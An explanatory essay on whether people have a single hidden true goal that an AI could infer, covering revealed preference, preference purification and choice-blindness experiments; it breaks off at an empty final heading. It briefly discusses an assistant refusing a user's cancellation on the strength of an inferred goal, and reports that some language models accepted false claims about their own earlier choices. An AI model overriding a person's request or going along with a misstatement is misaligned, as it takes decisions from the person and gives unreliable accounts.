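# Does a person have one hidden true goal, and can an AI read it?

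## The idea that each person has one hidden true goal

The hidden-goal model is the view that each person has one true goal, which explains their behaviour, which a capable enough observer could uncover, and which others ought to serve. The name is not standard, and few writers explicitly defend the whole view, but parts of it appear in economics, psychology, medicine and AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to act as people want. The model is attractive in alignment because it gives an AI system a definite task, which is to find the person's goal and pursue it.

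Suppose a person asks an AI assistant one evening to book a 6 a.m. exercise class for the next day. At 5:30 a.m. they cancel and ask for an evening class instead, and that night they ask for 6 a.m. again. After three weeks, the assistant has booked and cancelled fifteen morning classes and booked some evening ones. Two friends assume there is one thing the person really wants, but they disagree about what it is. One thinks the person wants to train before work but lacks the willpower, while the other thinks the person wants to train in the evening and fools themselves at bedtime.

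### Four claims

Their shared conviction contains four separate claims:

- Existence: the person has a goal that was there before anyone asked, and it explains what they do.
- Uniqueness: they have only one.
- Recoverability: enough evidence about what they say and do would identify it.
- Authority: where the goal conflicts with what the person says or chooses, a helper should follow the goal.

A formula can give a unique answer about what a person wants even if the person had no goal beforehand. Suppose the person has no standing want about class times, and makes up an answer each night and each morning from how tired they are and how the day went. The gym could still run three weeks of bookings through a formula and get a score for each class time. Anyone with the log would compute the same scores, and the person might even agree to be bound by them, but no existing goal produced the bookings.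 This is plausible, since *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects decades of research in which people seem to assemble their preferences on the spot. For instance, people view a medical treatment more favorably when the description gives the chances of survival than when it gives the matching chances of death.

A person does not have one true goal if they have two goals that are both real. The economist Thomas Schelling, in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, described someone who cannot get up when the alarm goes off as behaving "as if two selves were alternately in command". He declined to say whether there really are two selves, but he was struck that people manage themselves much as they would manage somebody else, by putting the alarm clock across the room. In the exercise case, an observer could infer one goal from the bedtime requests and the other from the cancellations,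 and the assistant might have some reason to serve each.

Even if the person has one definite goal, the log does not identify it. The same entries fit a person who wants to train before work but lacks the willpower at dawn, a person who wants to train in the evening but is too hopeful at bedtime, and a person who likes going to sleep feeling virtuous but has no interest in the class. Another month of the same entries would not be enough to distinguish these people. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, explains that any behaviour would perfectly serve a large set of goals. This is a known obstacle for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from behaviour.

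Even if a person has one true goal and an AI can read it, that goal may not have authority over what the person asks for. Suppose an assistant has correctly worked out that someone's one goal is to get fit and that morning classes serve it best. At half past five, the person asks to cancel a class. Someone could accept that the assistant is right about the goal and still think it should not refuse, because the person is entitled to decide how to spend their own morning. Inferring the goal directly from behaviour does not solve this problem. Gabriel sees no clear reason why preferences inferred that way should carry authority, given that people act out of addiction or ignorance, or have learned to want little because they never had much.

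### From choices to numbers

Economists and AI researchers share a small vocabulary for all this. A preference, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) defines it, is a subjective comparison: this person ranks X above Y. Suppose the ranking is complete, so that it covers every pair of options (ties allowed). Suppose it is also transitive, so that anyone who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, ranks X at least as high as Z. Then one can usually express it as a utility function u, which gives each option a number such that

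u(X) > u(Y) exactly when the person prefers X to Y.

The numbers represent only the order of a person's preferences. Scores of 2 for the evening class and 1 for the morning class mean the same as scores of 900 and 3. Economists need further evidence, usually from choices between gambles, to measure how much stronger one preference is than another.

Machine learning mostly works with a reward function, a rule that gives every situation or action a number saying how good it is for the person. The value of a whole course of events is then the sum over time,

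U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T),

where s is the situation at each step and a the action. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out a limit. Because the numbers attach to single moments, a reward function cannot easily express the desire to keep a promise, unless the description of each situation already includes the relevant history. The person who books at night may want exactly that, to keep to the plan they made. A reward function defined only over the bed, the hour and the alarm has no place for it.

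Revealed preference is the economists' practice of inferring a person's ranking of options from their choices. If someone chooses X when Y is available, economists infer that they rank X at least as high as Y. This works only if the choices are consistent, and the usual test is the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that a person who chooses X when Y is available must never choose Y and not X when both are available. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2023) explains that when choices satisfy the axiom, the inferred ranking is complete and transitive, and it accounts for the choices. When the axiom fails, either completeness or transitivity has failed, but the violation alone does not show which.

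The choices in the exercise log fail the test. At night the person chooses the 6 a.m. class over the evening class, and at dawn, offered the same two classes, chooses the evening one. An economist could pool the choices, but the rule would then rank the two classes equally, which is plainly wrong for someone who has bothered to cancel fifteen times. Or the economist could describe the options more finely, so that a 6 a.m. class eight hours away and a 6 a.m. class in half an hour count as different things. That makes the choices consistent, but they now concern different options, and the log doesn't show which choice should take priority.

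A person can also fail the test without being muddled. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visitor would rather stay at a friend's house for tea than go home, but goes home when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the visitor has learned something about the friend from the offer.

The idea of revealed preference goes back to 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice. He wanted to rid economics of mental states altogether, so on his account choices did not reveal anything behind them. Most economists did not go that far, and philosophers still argue over whether preferences cause choices or only summarise them. The hidden-goal model also uses choices as evidence, but it infers from them the kind of mental state Samuelson wanted to remove.

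Rankings can also have gaps, and the encyclopedia entry distinguishes three kinds. Some can be filled in only one way, when the person reflects or learns more and discovers a ranking they already had. Others could be filled in several ways, and the outcome is open until one of them happens. Some are never filled. For example, a person may be unable to say whether they would rather see the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. Under the hidden-goal model, reflection would fill every gap in exactly one way.

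### Predicting, interpreting and deciding

A lot of confusion about what people want comes from treating three tasks as one: predicting what someone will choose, interpreting their words, and deciding what should count as what they want. Prediction doesn't require attributing a goal to the person. After three weeks, the assistant could forecast the next cancellation from the log. When the person says "Book me the 6 a.m.", they mean tomorrow, at the usual gym. The assistant can interpret that correctly and the person may still cancel the booking. Neither the forecast nor the meaning of the request settles whether the bedtime request or the dawn cancellation should count as what the person wants. Deciding that takes a judgement about what a helper owes to someone.

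Gabriel lists six things an AI system might try to follow: a person's instructions, their expressed intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests, and moral values. He treats the choice among these as a normative question, which we can't answer from data about behaviour alone.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses a public dataset in which 1,396 people reported how much seven qualities of an AI's answers mattered to them, then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. Among answers to the same prompt, features the survey hadn't asked about, such as length, formatting and refusal language, were associated with the ratings at least as closely as text-based measures of the seven qualities were. Length and formatting are therefore useful for forecasting ratings, but they could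 mislead us about what people want from an answer. The text-based measures are also only stand-ins for the qualities people had in mind, so imperfect measurement may explain part of the result.

### The assumption in AI research

Some current work has a symbol for the hidden goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) is a mathematical study of how capable systems with imperfect objectives could cause disaster. It uses r* for the "true reward function", which expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes and is unknown to the AI. The AI pursues an approximation of r*, and the theorems concern how much harm the difference between the two can do.

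*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) describes a benchmark for AI agents in which the simulated user has a "latent intent" that the agent must infer from the user's messages. The benchmark checks the agent's final answer against the known answer to an original one-message task. This design gives each simulated user exactly one hidden goal, which is reasonable in a test but is not evidence about real people.

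*What is ambitious value learning?*, an online essay, describes the boldest version of this idea, a proposal to learn from human behaviour a utility function that captures "what humans care about" and have an AI maximise it. The essay expresses doubt that this is the right aim. In the comments, one reader defends the existence of a true utility function almost by definition: rank all possible sequences of actions, take the best, and call whatever function makes that sequence optimal the true one. Another reader found this as obscure as the phrase it replaced. The objection seems right, because the defence assumes that a person has a complete ranking, which was the point in dispute.

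Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined how common such assumptions are. They started from four much-cited papers on training AI with human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that focused on values. Two annotators assessed each paper using thirteen questions. Of the 94 papers, 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87% used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly, in their technical method.

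The sample grew out of papers on human feedback, which favours methods that maximise a learned reward, so the 87% is not very surprising. Annotators agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper treats values as preferences or as principles, and 75.1% of the time on whether it defines values. They agreed only 51% of the time on whether it treats values as fixed or changing, so the finding that 53% of papers treat values as fixed is not very reliable.

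Using preferences as a stand-in for values doesn't commit a researcher to hidden goals either. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", one of the four starting papers, says that GPT-3 was fitted to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the labellers and the researchers themselves, and not to any broader notion of human values. The review is better evidence of a habit than of a shared belief in hidden goals, because most of the researchers it covers built on preferences without first saying what a value is. A field that works this way can take on all four claims without anyone having argued for them.

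### What the model does well, and an alternative

One reason to model a person's goals as a single function is that it is compact. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject this model as a general account of people, but they grant that compactness is part of what makes utility and reward functions useful. A full list of the comparisons a person would make would be enormous and give little guidance in a new situation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think a single reward function is good enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost or time against comfort.

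A computer can also maximise a function by searching for the action with the highest score, even if the person would never have thought of it. This makes ambitious value learning appealing, because a system that has learned what people want might do better on their behalf than they would themselves, while a system that imitates them can at best match them.

The model also explains how a helper can recognise a mistake. Suppose the person sets the alarm for 6 p.m. by accident and sleeps through the class. A helper who equates wanting with doing must conclude that they wanted to miss it, while one who accepts that behaviour can serve a goal badly can point to the alarm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite systems that infer goals from failed plans in much this way. But the helper needs an account of which actions are mistakes, and a wrong account leads the helper to infer the wrong goal. The two friends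 disagree about whether the dawn cancellation is a mistake, though everyone would agree that the alarm was.

A helper can work with several legitimate conditions instead of looking for one true goal. These are circumstances of choosing, or standards for judging the result, that have a fair claim to represent what the person wants. They include the request as worded, a choice made in advance, a choice made in the moment, and a considered judgement, such as what the person thinks of the whole arrangement when looking back over the three weeks. The helper considers them all without claiming to know which one expresses what the person really wants. It can rank an option first if they all favour it, but leaves the options unranked if they conflict, as they do over the 6 a.m. class. Economists have a formal version of this procedure.

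## Coffee mugs and cafeterias: economists' search for true preferences

Behavioural economists, who bring psychology into the study of choice, have spent decades collecting examples of choices that conflict the way the exercise bookings do. Many have also tried to resolve the conflicts by asking what a person would have chosen without making any mistakes, and treating the answer as what the person truly prefers.

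### Mugs and snacks

In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) randomly divided 77 students into three groups. Sellers received a coffee mug and marked whether they would sell it at each of a series of prices from $0 to $9.25. Choosers received no mug and marked whether they would rather have a mug or that amount in cash at each price. Buyers marked whether they would buy a mug at each price. The median valuation was $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers.

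Sellers and choosers faced the same options, since at any price each would end up with either a mug or that sum of money. They differed only in whether they already owned the mug. A repeat with 117 students gave medians of $7.00 for sellers and $3.50 for choosers. In related experiments, the gap between buyers and sellers persisted over four or five rounds of trading, so inexperience is not a good explanation. The sellers and choosers were different people, but they were assigned at random, so a typical chooser would probably have asked for about twice as much if given a mug to sell.

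Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 employees at workplaces in Amsterdam, without telling them it was an experiment. Each person picked a snack to receive a week later, either fruit (an apple or a banana) or something less healthy, such as a Mars bar or crisps. Half chose just after lunch and half late in the afternoon, when most people are hungrier. Half of each group were due to receive their snack after lunch and the other half late in the afternoon, which made four groups of 50. A week later, the experimenters let everyone choose again.

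| Time of first choice | Time of delivery | Chose fruit a week ahead | Of those, switched to an unhealthy snack on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late afternoon | Late afternoon | 22% | 82% |
| After lunch | Late afternoon | 44% | 82% |
| Late afternoon | After lunch | 56% | 69% |
| After lunch | After lunch | 74% | 62% |

People who made the first choice when they were probably hungry picked less fruit, even though the snack was a week away. A week later, most of those who had picked fruit changed their minds, while no more than 8% of any group switched from an unhealthy snack to fruit.

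### Which choice is the mistake?

Owning a mug for a few minutes is not a good reason to value it twice as highly, so it is hard to defend both prices. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, accept this but point out that it leaves open whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Nothing in the experiment favours the average, $5.12, either.

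The snack choices are no easier to judge, and Read and van Leeuwen give reasons to favour each one. They start from the principle that what should count is what people will want when the snack arrives, which favours the second choice. But they also suggest that people use the first choice to impose their "better judgment" on their future selves. Simple misprediction doesn't explain the switching very well, because people who were about equally hungry on both occasions also switched, and they could have predicted what they would want from what they already wanted.

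Read and van Leeuwen use a standard model in which a person counts immediate enjoyment in full but multiplies everything later by a factor β, which is at most 1. Suppose, to adapt their numbers, that fruit is worth 25 when eaten and 200 afterwards, that chocolate is worth 100 and 100, and that β is 0.5. On the day, chocolate wins:

fruit: 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125

chocolate: 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150

A week ahead, all of the value lies in the future, so β applies to everything and fruit wins:

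fruit: 0.5 × (25 + 200) = 112.5

chocolate: 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100

An economist who thinks β is a bias can set it to 1 and conclude that the person truly prefers fruit, by 225 to 200. An economist who thinks β measures how much the person cares about the present will find nothing to correct. Both interpretations fit the choices equally well, so more snack data would not settle the disagreement.

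### The cafeteria director

In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) imagine a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. The director could arrange the food to make customers as well off as possible, at random, to make them as obese as possible, or to give them what they would choose on their own. Sunstein and Thaler argue that if the order changes what people pick, "their true 'preferences' do not formally exist", so the director cannot carry out the last option. Since the food has to go in some order, they recommend the one that makes customers best off, with every dish still available to anyone who wants it.

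This raises the question of who decides what makes a customer better off. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein promise to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They add that people often make decisions they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues take this to mean that the director should work out what each customer would choose under those conditions. They call the procedure preference purification, a term from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. It reconstructs what someone would have chosen without errors of reasoning and treats that as their true preference.

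Economists can deny that people's actual choices reveal consistent preferences and still look for true preferences, meaning those that people's choices would reveal if they made no errors.

"As judged by themselves" could also refer to what people think afterwards. Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, distinguishes people who already had clear preferences, people with a self-control problem, and people who would be content with either outcome. Sugden (2017), in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, replied that *Nudge* switches between two interpretations of the phrase and would have been less persuasive if it had kept to one. Collins, in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes from their exchange about Thomas, a patient who will be happy with his decision about an operation whichever way the doctor steers him. If the standard is his later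 satisfaction, either recommendation makes Thomas better off, so the doctor still doesn't know which to give.

### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues' objection to purification starts from what the cafeteria director needs. The standard must not depend on how the food is arranged, because a purified preference that changed with the display would not help the director choose a display. It must also be the customer's own judgement, since otherwise the director could ask a dietician. An objective measure such as price ranks options consistently, but nothing guarantees that a person's judgements will. So the director has to assume that each customer has a capacity for reasoning that, without interference, would produce one consistent ranking of the food wherever it was placed.

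Infante and colleagues call this assumed capacity the inner rational agent. On this view, attention, hunger and temptation form a psychological shell around this agent, and purification is an attempt to see through the shell.

They find no psychological basis for such an agent. Prominent food attracts more attention, which explains why people take whichever of the cake or the fruit is in front. Calling one of those choices correct adds nothing to the explanation. Some psychologists divide the mind into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, reflective System 2. We cannot just assume that System 2 is the inner agent, because slow reflection is also a psychological process and may not produce consistent preferences.

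Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, an ordinary customer who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but no limits on attention, information, cognitive ability or self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. He still has to decide how much health is worth how much enjoyment, and no known rule of reasoning settles that. Self-control would help him act on a conclusion, but he hasn't reached one. If he then takes the cake because it is more prominent, he has made no error of reasoning.

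If a fully rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent the missing preference, arbitrarily if necessary. That would make him consistent, but an imaginary person's arbitrary choice is not evidence of what Joe prefers, which is what the director wants to know.

Careful thinkers also disagree with themselves about gambles. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, people first choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000. Many people take the certain money in the first choice and the larger prize in the second. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, rules this out. Writing u for the value of a prize in millions, and counting nothing as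 zero, the first choice implies

u(0.5) > 0.10 u(2.5) + 0.89 u(0.5), and therefore 0.11 u(0.5) > 0.10 u(2.5),

which means that the person should also take the 11% chance of $500,000 in the second. The theory requires people to change one of the two choices, but either change would do.

The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped found the theory, made the pair of choices it forbids himself. He then redescribed the gambles as draws from a hundred numbered tickets, reconsidered his preferences, and reversed his second choice, saying he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues don't object to the reversal, but they see no reason to think that his line of reasoning was the only correct one. Someone else could accept the theory, reflect just as carefully, and reverse the first choice instead.

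Some economists purify such choices with a formula. Infante and colleagues discuss one proposed by Han Bleichrodt and others. In their example, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor estimates how the patient weights probabilities and how much more heavily losses count than gains, then resets both to the values that expected utility theory requires. Under this method, people who make the Allais choices count as having misjudged the probabilities, because they give more weight to the step from 99% to 100% than to the one from 10% to 11%. But the experimenter told them the probabilities, and they could presumably repeat them correctly, so it is hard to say what false belief the formula removes.

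Infante and colleagues would accept the formula as what they call regularisation, which means fitting untidy data to a model that someone needs to use. An economist mapping unemployment may have to assign one home address to a person who has two, without supposing that one of them is the true home. The doctor has to decide, and a regularised ranking may be the best available basis. The gym's formula for scoring class times can be useful in the same way, even if the person had no goal that corresponds to the scores.

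### Where purification works

In some retail energy markets, competing suppliers sell an identical product under different tariffs. When the tariffs are complicated, customers often don't choose the one that would cost them least. Infante and colleagues think it is reasonable to call this a mistake and to say the customers have a true preference for the lower bill.

If we assume that people would rather pay less for the same energy, we can work out the best tariff for a customer from prices alone, even if the customer is confused. Nothing similar ranks an apple against a Mars bar, or a mug against $5. This method also requires the products to be identical. If one supplier offered better service or cleaner power, the customer would have to weigh that against the price, and might not want the cheapest tariff.

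### Can purification do without an inner agent?

Hausman replied that purification needs no inner agent. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe and answer his comment in *'On the Econ within'*. Hausman imagines a Joe who generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks these ordinary facts are enough to conclude that health matters more to Joe than sweets do, and so he would prefer the fruit if he were free of error.

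Infante and colleagues answer that they meant only an assumed capacity to reach one consistent judgement, not a literal person inside Joe. They then add detail to Hausman's story. Their Joe cares about his health but also about small pleasures, and he thinks there is a time for resolve and a time for spontaneity. When he sees his waistline in the mirror, he regrets the cake. In the cafeteria he judges that the cake is worth it, and he might equally regret having to eat the fruit if he found he had brought too little money for the cake. Asking Joe which setting brings out his true self may not help, because his answer could depend on where he is when we ask.

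So the disagreement is partly about what Joe is like, which we could investigate. If he says with the fork in his hand that he shouldn't be eating the cake, then his view of what matters is the same in the cafeteria as at the mirror, and Hausman's interpretation is convincing. If he defends the cake in the cafeteria and condemns it at the mirror, Hausman needs a reason to favor the judgment Joe makes at the mirror. Hausman also proposed eliciting preferences in experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues doubt that this is possible, since for some pairs of options people choose one but put a higher price on the other.

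A later defence relies on structural rationality instead of psychological processes. A person is structurally rational if their attitudes fit together, however those attitudes arose. Joe's purified preferences are the ones he would have if his attitudes were coherent but otherwise as close as possible to his actual ones. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing the fruit, and knows the choice is up to him, but intends to take the cake. These attitudes conflict, and replacing the intention to take the cake would make them coherent.

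This removes the inner agent, but it doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Joe could become coherent with a different single change, by giving up the intention to stay healthy. Defenders can break the tie by appealing to the widely shared belief that health is usually good for people. That may be sensible, but then the answer is decided by general knowledge about human welfare, not by Joe's own attitudes. Defenders who do this can also treat purified preferences as fallible evidence of what is good for Joe, which is a more modest aim than finding out what he really wants.

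Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, argues that purifiers face a dilemma. If purified preferences are actual mental states, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own better judgement, which is implausible for people who make the Allais choices. If they are only the preferences a person would have in better circumstances, they may have little to do with what the person cares about now. For example, someone who already knew everything might have no wish to read, but that doesn't justify taking books away from an ignorant person who wants to learn.

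Thoma starts from people's desires about features of the options, such as taste, health and cost, and treats overall preferences as something people construct from these desires when they have to choose. A preference can then be mistaken by the person's own standards if they misunderstood which option has which features. But the desires are often too vague to determine a single ranking. Thoma allows that a rational person might need to pick one ranking and stick to it, perhaps to avoid exploitation by others. Still, an arbitrary ranking would be more precise than the desires behind it, and a planner who enforced it could overrule choices that were not against the person's interests. Thoma therefore rejects complete purified rankings and defends a criterion by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. It leaves two options unranked when choices between them conflict and neither choice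 is clearly a mistake.

### How much of the hidden-goal model survives

A weaker form of the claim that a goal exists before anyone asks still holds. Joe cares about health and pleasure before he enters the cafeteria, and this helps explain what he does there. It is much less likely that he arrives with a finished ranking, or that the students arrived with a price for the mug in mind. Kahneman and colleagues concluded that people seem to value an object more as soon as they receive it, which suggests that the experiment helped create the valuation it measured.

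We can't assume that everyone has a single true ranking of their options. The SuperReasoner example shows that removing every error from someone's reasoning need not produce one, although a thought experiment can't prove that real people lack one. People choosing among energy tariffs probably do have a single relevant ranking, and so does Joe if he thinks he shouldn't eat the cake even while he is eating it.

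If a person has no single ranking of the options, an observer has nothing to recover. Even if there is one, the observer has to know which influences on a choice are errors, and may not be able to tell from the choices alone, as the two readings of β show. The tariff case avoids this problem because we can identify the error by comparing bills.

Even when people are wrong only about how to get what is good for them, it is doubtful that others have the authority to overrule them. Thoma asks why we should stop deferring to people in this case if we defer to them when they are wrong about what is good for them. Someone who finds a customer a cheaper tariff has a good reason to mention it, but would need a further reason to switch the account without asking.

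## Choice blindness: people who explain choices they did not make

If an assistant can't tell what someone wants from fifteen cancelled bookings, it could ask. Most people can say what they prefer and give a reason. If they find that reason by looking inward at whatever produced the choice, a good interview might reveal the goal behind the bookings. Psychologists have argued for decades about how far to trust such reasons, and some of the most striking evidence comes from a card trick.

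### Swapping the photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed each of 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table and, on some trials, asked the person to pick it up and explain the choice. On three trials, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph and slid the hidden copy across instead, so the person picked up a photograph of the face they had rejected.

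The researchers excluded two people who saw through the trick because it was performed clumsily. The other 118 were shown 354 swaps and noticed 46 of them (13%) at the time, counting any sign that they thought something was wrong. Afterwards the experimenter asked increasingly pointed questions, explained the trick, and let anyone who then reported a suspicion point out the faces involved. Including these later reports, people detected at most 26% of the swaps. Even that is probably too high for unsuspecting people, because someone who has caught one swap watches for the next. The rate fell significantly when the researchers discarded every trial after a person's first detection.

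People had two seconds, five seconds, or as long as they liked to choose. Those with unlimited time noticed more swaps, but they caught no more than 27% at the time, even when the faces were dissimilar. When the experimenter described such a swap to the people who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted it.

Some explanations fitted only the face in the person's hand. *Choice Blindness* (Johansson, 2006) gives the example of someone who cited earrings that only the rejected woman wore. Other explanations fitted only the original choice, as when a person praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding. Many would have fitted either face. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap scored them as just as emotional, specific and certain as the others.

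An interviewer therefore can't pick out an invented reason by how fluent or confident it sounds. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people also invent reasons when nobody has swapped anything, but their experiment can't test this because it relies on a swapped photograph to show that a reason was invented.

### Opinions people care about

People might notice a switch in their moral views more readily than a switch in their choice between strangers' faces. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether to forbid large-scale government surveillance of e-mail. When participants turned the page, a slip of paper stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed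 reversed statements underneath. For example, "forbidden" became "permitted", while the rating beside it stayed the same. The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain three answers, two of them reversed.

People corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued for the opposite of their original view clearly enough that all three independent raters agreed they had done so. People with more extreme ratings were more likely to notice, but they missed 31% of the reversals on statements they had rated 1 or 9.

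Before Sweden's 2010 election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered people's answers to a survey of campaign issues so that each person's total favoured the coalition that person opposed (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). People corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain. When they stated their voting intention again, 10% had switched sides and another 19% had gone from a definite preference to undecided.

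In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) repeated the procedure before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. Their 56 face-to-face participants missed 60% of the altered answers, but nobody who had favoured a candidate changed their vote. In an online version that about 3,100 people completed, 5% of those who saw altered answers changed their voting intention, against 3.9% of those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the voters said they had strong feelings against the other party. A person can be easily confused about a particular policy and still be quite sure whom to vote for.

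Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested the swap on the kind of judgement that developers use to train chatbots, in which paid raters pick the better of two answers. Each of the 50 raters saw four swaps, in which the page where they explained their choice showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps. One rater had chosen an answer explaining that the "morning star" was Venus, then praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

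Developers don't swap answers in real training, so the 91% is not an error rate for their data. But it suggests that making raters write a justification is a poor check on how firm their preference was. Replacing the raters with language models doesn't reliably help. Wu told fifteen models that they had picked the answer they had rejected. Nine of them almost always objected when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When the reasoning was removed and only the choice remained, one of those nine, DeepSeek-R1, accepted the false claim 52% of the time, up from 1.5%.

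### Did people really fail to notice?

People who don't object to a swapped choice may still have noticed the swap. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between colour photographs and swapped eight of their thirty choices. The participants objected aloud to 56% of the swaps. When they later looked through all thirty pairs for swaps, they identified 83% of the ones they had not objected to, and rarely picked an unswapped pair. Their pupils had also widened at the swapped pictures, as pupils do in surprise, whether or not they had objected. Ten people never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

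The objection that people silently notice the swaps is weaker for faces. In a second experiment by Grassi and colleagues, which used black-and-white portraits, the 23 participants could later identify only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. People can also blame a computer error or a wrong key press more easily than they can explain how they were handed the wrong photograph, though they may be reluctant to accuse an experimenter of cheating. In the 2005 experiment, many people were surprised or even disbelieving when they learned of the trick, which suggests they had not noticed it.

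So earlier studies probably overstated how often people are blind to a swap, but some people do seem to miss them. Wu's results support both points, since nine raters who had objected to nothing later described the swaps in a questionnaire. Whether people miss a swap or notice it and stay silent matters less for a system that asks questions than it does for psychology. If the system misstates someone's view and they politely go along, it learns the wrong thing even though they noticed.

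People can also miss a change to their answer while still remembering the original. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, asked 88 people to rate faces on a ten-point scale, then showed them some of their ratings altered by three points. People missed the alteration on nearly 41% of those trials. But when the researchers said they had altered some ratings and asked for the originals, people gave the altered rating only 3% of the time.

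Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues found in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018) that people's political attitudes could change lastingly after they came to believe they had held a different view and gave reasons for it. An interviewer who asks someone to defend a mistaken summary of their opinion may therefore change the opinion to match the summary.

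### Observing a reason or inferring it

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) proposed that people often explain their own behaviour without having observed its causes. They infer the causes from general ideas about what makes people act, much as they would for somebody else. In the paper's best-known example, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When explaining their choice, they talked about differences between the stockings, and nobody mentioned position.

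An inferred reason may well be right. Someone who buys an umbrella in a downpour and says it was because of the rain is correct, whether or not they introspected. Inference goes wrong when common sense overlooks the real cause, such as an item's position on a table.

Philosophers still dispute what the stocking experiment shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics are wrong about what introspection is supposed to report. It seems possible to report correctly that one pair felt nicer without knowing that its position was the reason.

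*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that people do know how they choose. Participants made a hundred choices between two homes to rent, each described by nine features such as size, kitchen quality and traffic, and then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting models to the choices, allowing for shortcuts such as deciding on one feature alone. The correlation between reported and estimated weights (1 would be a perfect match) averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films.

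About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report. Excluding such people lowered the three averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. These results surprised specialists. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for the homes, and only three of them had predicted one as high as 0.80. People were worse at describing their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly said which shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

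Participants could have worked out their weights by thinking back over their choices, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person to estimate the weights accurately. These observers did fairly well, but the participants did better, by 0.17 on average for homes and 0.25 for films. The participants evidently knew something that was not in the record of their choices. Introspection is the natural explanation, although Morris and colleagues can't rule out other private knowledge, such as memories of earlier choices.

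These findings are compatible with the stockings study. Morris and colleagues printed the features in a table, told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and later asked about the same features, so nobody had to discover an influence they didn't suspect. Participants' accuracy also concerns choices they had already made in the experiment, and the researchers caution that people might weigh the features differently when renting a real home.

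### A pair of bets

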